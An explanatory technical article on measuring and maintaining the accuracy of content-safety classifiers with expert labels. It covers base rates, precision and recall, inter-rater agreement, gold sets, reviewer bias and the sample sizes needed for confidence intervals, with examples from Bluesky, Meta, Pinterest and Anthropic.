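# Keeping automated safety classifiers accurate with expert review: how many labels are needed and when to collect them

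## What safety classifiers do and why experts must keep checking them

A safety classifier is a model that scores content as harmful or harmless under a written policy. Social networks run these models on posts, pictures and videos, and AI companies run them on chatbot users' messages and the chatbot's replies. People can read only a tiny share of this content, so the classifier's decision is final for most items. A company learns how often those decisions are wrong from the few items that people check. The most careful checks are expert labels, which are judgments on single items by people trained in the policy or its subject matter, such as chemists for a policy on chemical weapons.

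### From content to verdict

A classifier assigns a score, usually between 0 and 1, to an item (a post, an image, a prompt, or a prompt with its reply). The operator picks a threshold, and the system flags every item that scores above it. What happens to a flagged item is a separate decision. The platform may delete the post or cover it with a warning, the chatbot may refuse to answer, or the item may go into a review queue, where people decide what to do with it.

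The social network Bluesky publishes its moderation labels, which makes it unusually easy to inspect. In *Characterizing Bluesky Content Moderation Service*, Singh, Jarollahi and colleagues (2026) audited 10.7 million labels from 2025. Bluesky sends each image to a commercial service, Hive, which returns scores for about a hundred visual categories. A rule program called Automod then turns the scores into labels. In the published version of its rules, a self-harm score of 0.96 or more triggers the "self-harm" label. Half of all "porn" labels appeared within 5.5 seconds of the post, while the "rude" label, which people apply by hand, took a median of 8.4 days.

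Chatbot classifiers work the same way. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes the system that the AI company Anthropic uses to block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The system's policy is a set of rules written in plain language. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* gives college chemistry homework as an example of what the rules allow, and the synthesis of the most tightly controlled chemicals as an example of what they forbid. A model that needs very little compute scores every exchange using the chatbot's internal activations, and about 5.5% of traffic goes on to a classifier that needs more compute, for a combined score. A provider can also use such scores for misuse monitoring, where a flag directs investigators to an account without blocking anything.

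*Regime-Conditional Verification* (Sandoval and Topcu, 2026) defines a wrong verdict as one that conflicts with the operator's written policy. Nobody can check a prose policy by formal proof, so an expert or an LLM judge (a language model that labels items under the same policy) has to read the item and apply the policy to it. Their verdict is the reference label, which is treated as correct when scoring the classifier.

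### A million items a day

Suppose a classifier screens 1,000,000 items a day, of which 1,000 are harmful. It catches 90% of the harmful items and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones. The day's traffic then divides as follows.

| | Harmful | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 900 | 9,990 | 10,890 |
| Passed | 100 | 989,010 | 989,110 |
| Total | 1,000 | 999,000 | 1,000,000 |

Prevalence is the harmful share of all traffic, here 0.1%. Recall is the share of harmful items that the classifier flags, here 90%, and the miss rate is one minus recall, or 10%. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless items flagged, here 1%. Precision is the share of flagged items that are harmful. In a million items, the classifier flags 10,890, of which 900 are harmful, so precision is about 8.3%. About eleven in twelve flags are mistakes, although neither the miss rate nor the false-positive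 rate looks alarming on its own.

The cause is the low prevalence. With π for prevalence, R for recall and F for the false-positive rate,

precision = πR / (πR + (1 − π)F).

If R and F stay the same but 1% of traffic is harmful, precision rises to 47.6%. On a test set with equal numbers of harmful and harmless items, it would be 98.9%. Some benchmarks are balanced this way. *Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026) pools seven benchmarks and keeps the halves equal so that a model gains nothing by flagging everything. That is sensible for comparing models, but an operator can learn almost nothing about precision on live traffic from precision on a balanced set. To reach even 50% precision in the running example without losing recall, the operator would need a false-positive rate of 0.09%, eleven times lower than the current rate.

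A prevalence near 0.1% is realistic for a single kind of harm on a large platform. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) puts adult nudity at 0.07% to 0.08% of views on Facebook in the second quarter of 2026, and violent and graphic content at 0.20% to 0.21%. Meta's *Prevalence* explains that the company counts views rather than posts, and includes the violating views it failed to prevent. These figures are therefore closest to the harm left among passed items in the example, 100 in 989,110, rather than the example's overall prevalence.

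Meta's figures also show that the rate of false flags can depend heavily on whether it is measured as a share of all content or only of the content Meta acted on. Meta wrongly removed less than 0.1% of everything people posted in the third quarter of 2025, according to its *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026). But its precision on Facebook averaged about 91% at the end of June 2026, so roughly nine in a hundred actions were mistakes. The figures are from different quarters, but most of the gap comes from the different denominators.

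### Why misses are hard to see

In the running example, the classifier's accuracy, the share of all its verdicts that are correct, is 99.0%. A classifier that never flagged anything would be 99.9% accurate. In *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act*, Wei, Zufall and Jia (2023) built a filter from ten keywords and ran it on 1.7 million comments from news sites. The filter was nearly 95% accurate but caught 33% of the toxic comments.

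The European Commission's *Harmonised transparency reporting rules under the Digital Services Act now in effect* (2025) requires platforms to report their classifiers' accuracy in a common format. *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) collected the first results. Facebook reported an accuracy of 1.00 and a recall of 0.52. YouTube reported an accuracy of 0.989 for user content and a recall of 0.0015, which would mean that its automated systems caught three violations in every two thousand. The accuracy figures alone would not have revealed such low recall. The YouTube figure may partly reflect how the company counted, since platforms supply these numbers themselves and the paper found faults in the reporting of all eight platforms it examined.

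Another popular measure with the same limitation is the share of removed content that automated systems find before any user complains. Facebook (2021) reported that this share had risen from 23.6% to over 97% for hate speech, and acknowledged that it leaves out whatever the company missed.

To find harmful content that a classifier missed, people have to review items it passed. Singh and colleagues had annotators judge 1,000 posts that Bluesky had labelled and 1,000 random posts. The annotators agreed with Bluesky on 837 of the labelled posts, a precision of 83.7%. They found 27 harmful posts in the random sample, of which Bluesky had labelled 6, a recall of 22.2%. Although the two samples were the same size, the recall estimate is based on only 27 posts, so its standard 95% confidence interval is wide, from about 11% to 41%.

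The 84% precision that Singh and colleagues found is an average across nine labels, each represented by about 111 posts. But Bluesky applied "porn" 7.4 million times, with 100% precision in the sample, and "rude" only 220,000 times, with 51% precision. Weighting each label by its volume raises overall precision to about 95%, which estimates the share of all labelling decisions that were correct.

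That reweighting is possible only because the auditors know how likely each post was to enter the sample. A probability sample gives every item a known, non-zero chance of selection, and an audit is expert labelling of such a sample to measure error. User complaints and review queues are not probability samples. In the running example, experts who labelled the whole queue of 10,890 flagged items would know the precision exactly but would see none of the 100 misses.

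### Four jobs that go by the name of calibration

Engineers use "calibration" for several jobs that call for different labels.

| Job | What it changes | Does it need a probability sample? |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring error rates | Only the estimates | Yes: flagged items for precision, passed items as well for recall |
| Correcting scores | The map from raw score to probability | Yes, though experts may label some score ranges more heavily |
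| Setting the threshold | The cut-off | Yes, on both sides of the cut-off, if the target is precision or recall |
| Retraining | The classifier's weights | Not for the training data, but yes for testing the result |

From here on, "recalibration" means using fresh labels to correct the estimates, the score map or the threshold (the first three rows), without changing the classifier's weights.

Raw scores need correcting because they are seldom probabilities. If scores are well calibrated, 80% of the items scored 0.8 are harmful. In *Two Uncertainties Are Not One* (2026), a language model rated online comments for toxicity, and where it gave 0.97, the human average was 0.49. The usual remedy is to fit a function that maps raw scores to better-calibrated ones. Hu fitted a single number per model, which cut calibration error by a factor of 2.8 to 6.0 without changing any verdicts.

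Well-calibrated scores don't guarantee a low miss rate. Of the five models Hu ranked, OLMo-2-7B had the smallest calibration error before any correction but missed the most harm, 54% of it.

Moving the threshold changes verdicts. Lowering it raises recall and usually reduces precision, but it can't catch every harmful post. In the Bluesky audit, Singh and colleagues examined 36 harmful posts that the automated rules had missed. In 22 of them, a relevant score lay between 0.55 and the threshold, so a lower threshold could have caught them, though with more false flags. The other 14 scored high only in categories that Automod ignores, so Bluesky would have needed a new rule to catch them.

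An operator can also set a threshold without expert labels. For most of their experiments, Cunningham and colleagues chose the threshold at which a classifier refused 0.1% of the conversations in WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. This fixes how often the system flags conversations but does not measure what it misses. Their headline result, that the final system flagged 0.05% of live queries over a month, does not measure misses either. Anthropic's summary calls this the refusal rate on harmless queries, but the paper defines it as the share of all queries refused. The figure caps the false-positive rate at about 0.05%, but precision and recall cannot be calculated from it. To look for misses, the company had people spend an estimated 1,736 hours trying to get past the system.

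Retraining has the loosest requirements for where labels come from. Hard cases, user reports and synthetic examples can all help, and Anthropic trained its classifiers largely on synthetic data. But retraining changes the classifier's weights and therefore its error rates, so the old audit no longer describes the classifier in use.

### The maintenance loop and its cost in expert time

An audit goes out of date even if the classifier is not retrained, because traffic, policies and ideas of what counts as harmful all change after deployment. These changes are commonly called drift. Bugs can also cause errors, and Meta disclosed that one briefly more than doubled its false positives in late 2025. In the same quarter, the measured prevalence of nudity on Instagram rose from 0.06–0.07% to 0.09–0.11%. Meta attributed this rise to changes in how it trained its reviewers and organised their work,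 which affected the measurement itself. A gold set, a fixed collection of items with carefully adjudicated expert labels, helps to distinguish such a change among reviewers from a change in traffic.

To keep a classifier accurate, its operators repeatedly draw a sample, label it, estimate the error rates, correct the scores and the threshold, watch for drift, and repair what has broken. Computers do much of this work, and experts spend their time on a few of the steps.

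Sampling requires many labels because harm is rare. The Unofficial Google Data Science Blog's *Estimating the prevalence of rare events* (2019) says that estimating prevalence with a relative error of no more than 20% takes roughly 100 harmful items. In the running example, a uniform sample would need about 100,000 items to include that many. Reviewing them at one minute each would take about 1,670 hours, or 42 weeks of full-time work for one person. Misses are even rarer, at about one in every 9,900 passed items.

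Because experts disagree, a single label can take more than one judgment. Singh and colleagues had two people judge each of 2,000 posts and a third settle the 173 disagreements, so 2,000 labels took 4,173 judgments. Meta's *Precision* describes the same arrangement as an option for its own samples.

Calculating the estimates is just arithmetic, but each group that needs a separate estimate also needs enough labels of its own. EU rules require the largest platforms to report error measures for each of 24 official languages. Of the eight platforms that Trujillo and colleagues examined, only Facebook and Instagram covered all 24. Correcting the scores and the threshold also requires labels for items near the threshold, which tend to take experts the longest.

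Teams can monitor for drift mostly with unlabelled signals, such as the share of items flagged, but these signals miss some failures. Sandoval and Topcu point out that harm a classifier misses is counted as passed traffic, so the number of blocked items doesn't change. User reports do not fill this gap either. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy‑Violating Content with ML‑Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (2026), which describes a production system that estimates prevalence daily, found only a weak correlation between prevalence and confirmed user reports. When an alarm does go off, teams need fresh labels to find out whether the classifier's verdicts have got worse.

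Repairing a classifier requires one set of labeled items to fit the correction and another to test it. Sandoval and Topcu automated this process. Their system leaves the classifier unchanged and trains small add-on models to estimate when its decisions are wrong. After an alarm, the system labels new items, refits the add-ons, and accepts the repair only if recall and wrongful blocking on held-back items stay within set tolerances of their old values. If no repair passes, it labels more items, and it retrains the classifier only when the label budget (the maximum number of labels the operator can collect) runs out. Refitting the add-ons was enough in 79 of 100 simulated episodes of drift. This is decent evidence for trying recalibration before retraining, but weaker evidence about how many expert hours repair takes, because the drift consisted of harm categories injected from a benchmark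 and an LLM judge supplied the reference labels.

Companies are shifting moderation from people to AI, which raises the question of whether LLM judges could also take over all the checking. Bloomberg's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026) reported in March that the company would cut back on contract moderators. MediaPost's *Meta To Rely More Heavily On AI For Content Moderation* adds that human experts will still design, train, oversee and evaluate the systems. Meta has also begun to use AI in measuring prevalence. However, a model that enforces the policy and a model that grades the enforcement may share mistakes, and shared mistakes do not show up in the score. According to Wei and colleagues, a bad classifier wastes labels but leaves the estimate unbiased if it only helps choose which items people label, whereas its errors go straight into the estimate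 if its verdicts replace the human labels.

Some expert labels are therefore unavoidable, and every step of the loop uses the same limited supply. A team has to decide how many labels each step needs and whether to collect them on a fixed schedule or once something looks wrong.

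## How reliable expert labels are

How many labels a team needs depends partly on how good each label is. Experts make mistakes and disagree, so a team has to test them too. In *Decision Quality Evaluation Framework at Pinterest*, Tian, Paine and colleagues (2026) distinguish reliability from correctness. Reliability is how consistently different people label the same items, and correctness is how often their labels match those of the most trusted experts. Reliability is easier to measure because it needs no answer key, but high reliability doesn't guarantee correct labels, since reviewers may all misread a policy in the same way.

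### Raw agreement and kappa

Raw agreement is the share of items on which two reviewers give the same verdict. Suppose two reviewers label the same 1,000 items and each marks ten as harmful.

| | B: harmful | B: harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: harmful | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| A: harmless | 5 | 985 | 990 |
| Total | 10 | 990 | 1,000 |

The two experts agree on 990 of the 1,000 items, or 99%. But they agree on only five of the 15 items that at least one of them called harmful. Two people who each labeled ten items harmful at random would agree on about 98% of all items.

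Cohen's kappa corrects for this kind of luck:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e),

where p_o is the raw agreement and p_e is the agreement expected by chance, given how often each reviewer uses each verdict. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance. In the table, p_e is 0.01 × 0.01 + 0.99 × 0.99 = 0.9802, so kappa is about 0.49. If half the items were harmful, the same ten disagreements would give a kappa of 0.98.

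Kappa also depends on prevalence, so comparisons between samples can be misleading. If two reviewers each catch 90% of harmful items and wrongly mark 1% of harmless ones, with independent errors, their kappa is 0.80 on a balanced set. On traffic with a prevalence of 0.1%, it is 0.07, although their error rates are the same. A team should therefore compare kappas only between samples with similar shares of harm, and publish the four counts in the table so that others can do their own calculations.

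### How often experts agree on safety tasks

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) gives one of the few published agreement figures for highly qualified experts. Psychiatrists and psychologists reviewed more than 1,800 chatbot replies in conversations about psychosis, suicide and emotional reliance on AI. They agreed on whether a reply was desirable 71% to 77% of the time. OpenAI describes this as "fair" reliability but gives no kappa. Kappa would be between 0.42 and 0.54 if the clinicians approved of half the replies, but between 0.09 and 0.28 if they approved of 80%.

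Those percentages also give a rough estimate of how often a single clinician is wrong. If every reply has one right verdict and each clinician independently errs at the same rate e, two of them agree with probability (1 − e)² + e². Agreement of 71% to 77% then implies that e is between 13% and 18%, so a perfect classifier scored against one clinician's verdicts would appear to be wrong that often.

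OpenAI chose difficult conversations, so agreement on ordinary traffic is probably higher. Agreement was higher in the Bluesky audit, where two annotators disagreed on 173 of 2,000 posts (91% raw agreement). About 43% of the 2,000 posts were harmful by the final verdicts, and if both annotators marked roughly that share, their kappa was about 0.82. Recognising pornography is presumably easier than judging whether a reply to a suicidal person was good.

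### What a second and third opinion buy

Suppose three reviewers each err on 10% of items, independently of one another, and the majority verdict becomes the label. The label is wrong only if at least two of them err, which happens with probability 3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 0.028, or 2.8%. Five reviewers would cut the error rate to 0.9%.

If the first two reviewers agree, a third can't change the outcome, so a team can call one in only to break ties, as the Bluesky auditors did. This produces the same labels as having three reviewers judge every item. If reviewers err 10% of the time, the first two disagree on 18% of items, so each item takes an average of 2.18 judgments instead of three.

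When almost everything is harmless, rechecking only the harmful verdicts takes even less work. In the running example, about one in 10,000 passed items is harmful. A reviewer who wrongly marks 1% of harmless items as harmful will report about 100 harmful items in those 10,000, nearly all of them false, and inflate the estimate a hundredfold. A senior expert can recheck them in under two hours at a minute each. This won't recover harm that the reviewer overlooked, but a reviewer who overlooks 10% of harm lowers the estimate by only 10%. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy‑Violating Content with ML‑Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, which describes Pinterest's own system, makes the same argument about labels from language models. When Pinterest's estimate jumps, experts recheck the harmful verdicts that contributed most to it.

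This arithmetic assumes that reviewers err independently, but real reviewers share blind spots. Suppose again that each errs on 10% of items, but that half of those errors are on items that everyone gets wrong, perhaps because none of them knows a new slang term. A majority of three then errs 5.8% of the time, and adding more reviewers cannot bring the figure below 5%. The shared mistakes also raise agreement between any two reviewers from 82% to 91%, which makes them look more reliable even though each still errs on 10% of items.

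Pinterest's results suggest that such overlap is large in practice. Tian and colleagues compared a single trained but non-expert reviewer with a majority vote of three, on adult content that experts had labelled. The majority's accuracy was 3.6 percentage points higher and its miss rate 4.0 points lower. The paper doesn't report the underlying error rates, but the single reviewer must have missed at least 22.6% of the harmful items, because one language model in the same test caught 22.6 points more of them. If reviewers' errors were independent, a majority of three would have cut a 22.6% miss rate to 13.0%, a gain of 9.6 points. A gain of only 4.0 points means that reviewers tend to miss the same items, unless single reviewers miss more than 40% of harmful items. A later Pinterest test found gains in recall of 3.3 and 2.8 points in two policy areas.

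A team that wants independent errors needs reviewers with different training, languages or backgrounds. Three colleagues who attended the same briefing tend to make the same mistakes, so combining their labels improves accuracy less than the formula predicts.

### When disagreement is not an error

Voting also fails when the policy is vague, because the majority verdict then depends on who is on the panel. Tian and colleagues treat a low kappa as a sign that the policy is ambiguous or the training ineffective, and review both. Collecting more labels under the same policy would measure the disagreement more precisely but would not resolve it.

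Some cases have no answer under the rules as written. *RuleSafe-VL* (2026), a benchmark of moderation decisions about images with text, lets labellers mark a case "underdetermined" if the applicable rules do not lead to a single outcome. Its quality checks also exclude cases that nobody could decide without private information, such as the user's history. If a form offered only "harmful" and "harmless", experts would appear to disagree about both kinds of case.

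Experts who understand a policy can also disagree because their professional judgment differs. OpenAI attributes part of the disagreement among its clinicians to this. Suppose 60% of qualified clinicians would call a reply harmful and 40% would not. A random panel of three, deciding by majority vote, would find it harmful 65% of the time, and two such panels would reach the same verdict only 54% of the time. The 60% figure is a more informative label than a panel's verdict. A classifier that gives the reply a score of 0.6 matches expert opinion, and scoring it against a single panel's verdict would penalise it more or less at random.

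To tell these cases apart, a team can ask each expert which rule they applied, then show them the other's reasons. If one of them had overlooked a detail, the disagreement was an error. If both stand by different readings of the same sentence in the policy, that sentence needs rewriting. If they agree on what the rule means but not on how dangerous the message is, more discussion is unlikely to help. The operator still has to leave the item up or take it down, so someone with authority over the policy must decide, and should record that the label was a judgment call rather than an established correct answer.

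### Building and refreshing a gold set

Majority votes cannot reveal mistakes that all the labelers share, so a team also needs an answer key, or gold set, made by better-qualified people. According to Tian and colleagues, Pinterest takes candidates for its gold set from user reports and from the samples used to measure prevalence. A model uses each candidate's visual features to estimate how likely it is to belong to the existing set. The least likely candidates go to subject-matter experts, so that experts spend their time on content the set does not yet cover. The team tracks coverage by sorting images into 256 visual clusters and counting how many clusters appear in the set.

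The experts label the new items, settle disagreements and agree on a final verdict. Pinterest then publishes a numbered version of the set that nobody can alter, and ties every label to a particular version of the policy. The set is good for comparing reviewers or models on identical items, but precision measured on it does not apply to live traffic because it deliberately overrepresents rare and difficult content.

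Even an adjudicated set of gold labels contains mistakes, and each one causes correct answers to be marked wrong. One of the gold sets in Pinterest's later tests had already gone through a round of re-adjudication. If several reviewers working independently all contradict a gold label, an expert should recheck it before anyone retrains the reviewers.

New content and new policies both make a gold set obsolete. Pinterest adds fresh items with each release and tests its language model on the newest ones. It also reruns the same model on an unchanged older version of the set, where a drop in quality must come from a technical fault. When a policy changes, experts relabel the existing items under the new rules and keep the old labels. Comparing the two sets of labels shows which items are now classified differently, before the new policy affects any user. Pinterest then retests its reviewers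 and models against the new labels only.

The same method works when the reviewers change. As the previous section described, Meta attributed a rise in measured nudity on Instagram to better reviewer training and new workflows. Relabelling a stored sample from the earlier quarter under the new workflows would have made the two quarters' figures comparable.

### Why reviewers should not see the classifier's score

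Seeing a classifier's score moves an expert's label towards the classifier's verdict, which makes the classifier appear more accurate than it is. The expert has a reason to skim an item scored 0.02 and to look for a violation in one scored 0.98.

Suppose experts in the running example review everything but defer to the classifier on half of its 100 misses. They find only 50 of the misses, so measured recall is 900/950, or 94.7%, instead of 90%. If they also accept 5% of its 9,990 false flags, measured precision is 12.9% instead of 8.3%. These rates of deference are invented, but a team can measure its own by showing the classifier's score to a random half of its reviewers.

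For audits, the safest practice is to hide the classifier's score from reviewers and mix flagged and passed items together, since a reviewer who knows an item was flagged already knows the classifier's verdict. A second reviewer should not see the first reviewer's label either. In a review queue, showing the score may save enough time to be worth the bias, but the resulting labels are weaker evidence about the classifier's accuracy.

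### Does Meta's AI make fewer mistakes than people?

Comparisons between AI and human reviewers depend heavily on who supplies the reference labels. *AI vs. Human Moderators* (Levi, Levi and colleagues, 2025) tested six models, all long since superseded, on 1,500 videos that advertisers might want to avoid. Professional reviewers achieved an F1 score (the harmonic mean of precision and recall) of 0.98, compared with 0.91 for the best models. Human review cost $974, or about 65 cents a video, while the two best models cost $28 and $56.

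However, a senior colleague scored the human reviewers by checking a sample of their verdicts. Any mistake the colleague missed counted as a correct answer for the reviewer and as an error for any model that had got the video right. Pinterest avoided this by having experts make the reference labels separately. In its later tests, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored slightly higher than a single trained reviewer in two policy areas, measured by recall minus the false-positive rate. Newer models and different content probably explain part of the contrast with Levi and colleagues' result, but their choice of reference also favoured the human reviewers.

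A dispute about Meta, which is moving much of its moderation from people to language models, raises the same question. The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast*, a summary of Financial Times reporting, says that the models have already replaced about half of human moderation requests. Meta plans to exceed 90% for some types of content by the end of the year. The company says that in its tests, the newer systems made 13% fewer mistakes than people when enforcing its policies and found 10% more actual violations.

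Unnamed employees, however, told the Guardian in November that the systems often miss nuance, especially outside English, and take down posts that should stay up, according to Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken*. They also described "skeleton teams", some with half their former staff, and said wrongful removals had become harder to fix.

Both accounts could be true. If 80% of mistakes used to be in English and these fell by 20%, mistakes in all other languages could have risen by 15% and the total would still be 13% lower. The total could also rise while the error rate falls, if the AI makes many more decisions than people did. Employees who handle the failures would notice them whatever the error rate was, so their accounts are good evidence of what kinds of mistake occur but poor evidence of how often.

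To establish whether its AI is more accurate than ordinary reviewers, Meta would need reference labels that come from neither. If the ordinary reviewers' decisions were the reference, every disagreement would count as an AI error, so the AI could never score higher than they do. Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026) says that the company compares the AI's decisions with those of its "most experienced reviewers", which is a suitable reference if those reviewers don't see the AI's decisions first. It does not say whether they do, how the company chooses the items, or how results differ by language. A convincing test would have the AI and ordinary reviewers separately judge a random sample that includes content nobody removed, and have senior experts label the same sample without seeing either set of decisions.

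Appeals are a poor substitute for expert labels. They come only from users who noticed a removal and objected, so they don't cover harmful content that stayed up. Appeal decisions may also not be independent of the AI. Constantin (2026), in *Meta’s AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts*, reports that the only way to appeal a mistaken ban is often through more AI, but Meta says that people make the final decision on appeals against disabled accounts.

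Meta trains its models on past decisions by human reviewers, according to The Decoder, so the models may have inherited the reviewers' blind spots. Agreement between the two is therefore weak evidence that either is right. The co-chairs of Meta's Oversight Board, which reviews the company's moderation decisions, see potential for fewer wrongful removals but call the plan "not without risk" (Aswad, Carozza and colleagues, in *Meta’s Latest Approach Helps Deliver Content Moderation At Scale*). Meta's 13% is plausible as an average, but outsiders cannot check it from the published evidence. Whichever side is right, if the reported staff cuts remove experienced reviewers, Meta will lose the people who could supply the reference labels.

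### How exposure limits reviewers' hours

A team can't always get more labels by asking its experts to work longer. Levi and colleagues note that disturbing content has documented effects on moderators' wellbeing, and Pinterest cites this exposure as a reason to use a language model for bulk labelling and people for targeted checks. Neither source gives a safe number of hours, so the employer and its clinical advisers have to judge where to set any cap on hours.

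The amount of harmful content a reviewer sees varies widely between tasks. Suppose a team caps sensitive review at four hours a day, which is 240 items at one minute each. In a random sample of the running example's traffic, a reviewer would see about one harmful item every four days. The reviewer would see about 20 a day in the flagged queue and 120 a day in a balanced gold set. The cap therefore matters most for gold-set work and adjudication, which also need the scarcest experts.

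Repeated labelling exposes more people to distressing material, since three people have to watch a violent video to give three opinions on it. Teams can reduce this exposure by calling in the third reviewer only to break ties and by rotating experts between gold-set work and random audits. A team that plans its label budget in hours should count the hours spent on distressing material separately, because experts may reach their limit for that material before the total budget runs out.

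## How many labels it takes to measure precision and recall

Even if every label is correct, an audit's estimates are uncertain because it covers a small share of traffic, and another sample would give slightly different results. Measuring precision to within a few percentage points usually takes a few hundred labels, but measuring recall that accurately can take more than a hundred thousand.

### The formula for precision

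To estimate precision, experts label a random sample of n flagged items and count the harmful ones. If the true precision is p, the harmful share varies from sample to sample with a standard deviation of √(p(1 − p)/n). About 95% of a normal distribution lies within 1.96 standard deviations of its centre, so a 95% confidence interval extends on either side of the estimate by a half-width of

w = 1.96 √(p(1 − p)/n).

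Solving for the number of labels gives

n = 1.96² p(1 − p) / w².

If precision is about 90%, it takes 138 labels to measure it to within 5 points and 864 to measure it to within 2. Halving the margin of error takes four times as many labels. The volume of traffic hardly matters, since 138 labels give about the same margin of error for ten million flagged items as for ten thousand. The operator doesn't know the precision in advance but can use the figure from the last audit, or assume 50%, which requires the most labels (384 to measure it to within 5 points).

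A half-width of 5 points is less useful when precision is low. In the running example, precision is 8.3%, and 117 labels would give an interval of about 3% to 13%. Measuring it to within 1 point would take about 2,900 labels.

The formula also assumes that items are independent, which is false if many of them come from the same spammer or conversation. Anglin (2026), in *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models*, gives the standard correction. If each author contributes B items and the classifier's errors on an author's items have correlation ρ, the number of labels needed is multiplied by 1 + ρ(B − 1). With ten items per author and a correlation of 0.1, the 138 labels become 262.

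### When to use an exact interval

The normal approximation is unreliable when samples are small or the proportion is close to 0% or 100%. In the Bluesky audit, all of the roughly 111 sampled "porn" labels were correct, so the formula gives a precision of 100% with a margin of error of zero. The bootstrap, which estimates uncertainty by resampling the same labels, fails in the same way because the sample contains no errors to draw.

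Intervals also miss the true value too often in less extreme cases. In simulations from *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025), 95% intervals contained the true value 92.5% of the time with 100 items. In Anglin's simulations of samples of fewer than 50 with high true proportions, that rate sometimes fell to 60% or below.

The Clopper–Pearson interval avoids the approximation by using the binomial distribution directly. Its lower limit is the value of p at which a count as high as the observed one, or higher, would have a probability of only 2.5%. Its upper limit is the value at which a count that low, or lower, would have the same probability. For x harmful items among n, *Performance uncertainty in medical image analysis* (2026) gives the limits as

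lower = Beta⁻¹(0.025; x, n − x + 1), upper = Beta⁻¹(0.975; x + 1, n − x),

where Beta⁻¹(q; a, b) is the q-quantile of a beta distribution, a function in any statistics package. For 111 correct labels out of 111, the interval runs from 96.7% to 100%, which still allows about 240,000 mistakes among Bluesky's 7.4 million "porn" labels.

An exact interval contains the true value at least 95% of the time, but it is often wider than necessary. Bowyer and colleagues therefore prefer the Wilson interval, an approximation that stays accurate in small samples. The choice of interval matters less than the number of labels. For Bluesky's recall of 22%, the Wilson interval is 11% to 41% and the exact interval is 9% to 42%. The Wilson interval is a sensible default for routine reporting, but the exact interval is safer when the sample contains few or no errors and the operator wants to claim that errors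 are rare.

### Why recall costs so much more

The same formula applies to recall, but n then counts only the harmful items in the sample. *Needle in a Haystack* (Marchant and Rubinstein, 2020) shows that the number of labels needed in a uniform sample is therefore proportional to R(1 − R)/(w²π), where R is recall and π is prevalence. At a prevalence of 0.1%, measuring recall takes a thousand times as many labels as measuring a precision of the same value.

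| 95% half-width | Flagged items, for precision near 90% | Random items, for recall near 90%, at 1% prevalence | The same, at 0.1% prevalence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 35 | 3,500 | 35,000 |
| 5 points | 138 | 13,800 | 138,000 |
| 2 points | 864 | 86,400 | 864,000 |

Experts can instead sample flagged and passed items separately, as *Approximate Recall Confidence Intervals* (2012) describes for document searches. A modest number of labels on flagged items then gives a good estimate of how many harmful items the classifier catches. But with one miss in about 9,900 passed items, a uniform sample of 10,000 passed items would contain one miss on average, and none 36% of the time.

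Suppose the experts label 10,000 passed items and find one miss. The exact interval for the day's total then runs from about 3 misses to 551. Even if the operator knew that the classifier had caught 900 harmful items, its recall could be from 62% to 99.7%. Narrowing this to about 5 points either way would take about 123,000 labels, enough to find around 12 misses, which is not much better than sampling from all traffic. Choosing passed items partly by their scores can considerably reduce the number of labels needed (see the next section).

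People who use software to search large document collections have the same problem. According to *Heuristic Stopping Rules For Technology-Assisted Review* (2021), they often consider it too expensive to label a random sample just to estimate recall.

### What a sample with no misses proves

If experts label n passed items and find no harm, the rule of three gives an upper limit on how much they could have overlooked by chance. If a share p of passed items were harmful, the probability of a clean sample would be (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives

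p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n,

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. With 95% confidence, then, at most about 3/n of passed items are harmful. This is a one-sided limit. The upper end of a two-sided interval, which *Scoring What Matters* (2026) uses, replaces 0.05 with 0.025 and comes to about 3.7/n.

*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) applies the rule to tests of chatbots. A model that gives no harmful replies to 520 prompts could still have a harmful-reply rate of up to 0.57%, and 2,100 clean replies lower the limit to 0.14%. A model with a true rate of 0.1% would give no harmful replies in a 313-prompt test 73% of the time.

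Recall depends on how much harm the classifier catches as well as how much it misses, so a limit on the harmful share of passed items is not enough to set a limit on recall. In the running example, finding no harmful items in a sample of 3,000 passed items puts an upper limit of 0.1% on the harmful share. The classifier could still miss up to 989 harmful items a day while catching 900, so recall could be as low as 48%. Finding none in a sample of 1,000 would not even show that the classifier works. If it flagged nothing, 0.1% of passed items would be harmful, and a random sample of 1,000 would still contain no harmful items 37% of the time.

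Showing that recall is at least 90% would take about 30,000 labels with no misses among them. A classifier with exactly 90% recall would pass this test only 5% of the time, because a sample of that size would contain three misses on average. A classifier with 99% recall would pass about 74% of the time.

The rule also assumes that experts recognise all the harm in the examples they label. *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (Mohl, Gardner-Challis et al., 2026) calculates the effect of missed cases for a related task, in which people and language models read transcripts of AI agents taking a test and look for flaws in the test. Ruling out a flaw rate of 5% takes 59 transcripts in which the reader finds no flaw if the reader notices every flaw, but 119 if the reader notices half. More generally, the limit becomes 3/(ns) for a reader who notices a share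 s of the harm.

### Cheaper sources of harmful items

Since random samples contain so few misses, operators look for harmful items elsewhere. But recall on any set of items depends on the mix of harm in that set. Suppose half the harm in live traffic is blatant and half is subtle, and the classifier catches 98% of blatant harm and 82% of subtle harm. Its recall on live traffic is 90%. If nine-tenths of the harm in a test set is blatant, its recall there is 96.4%, and adding more items in the same proportions won't bring that figure closer to 90%.

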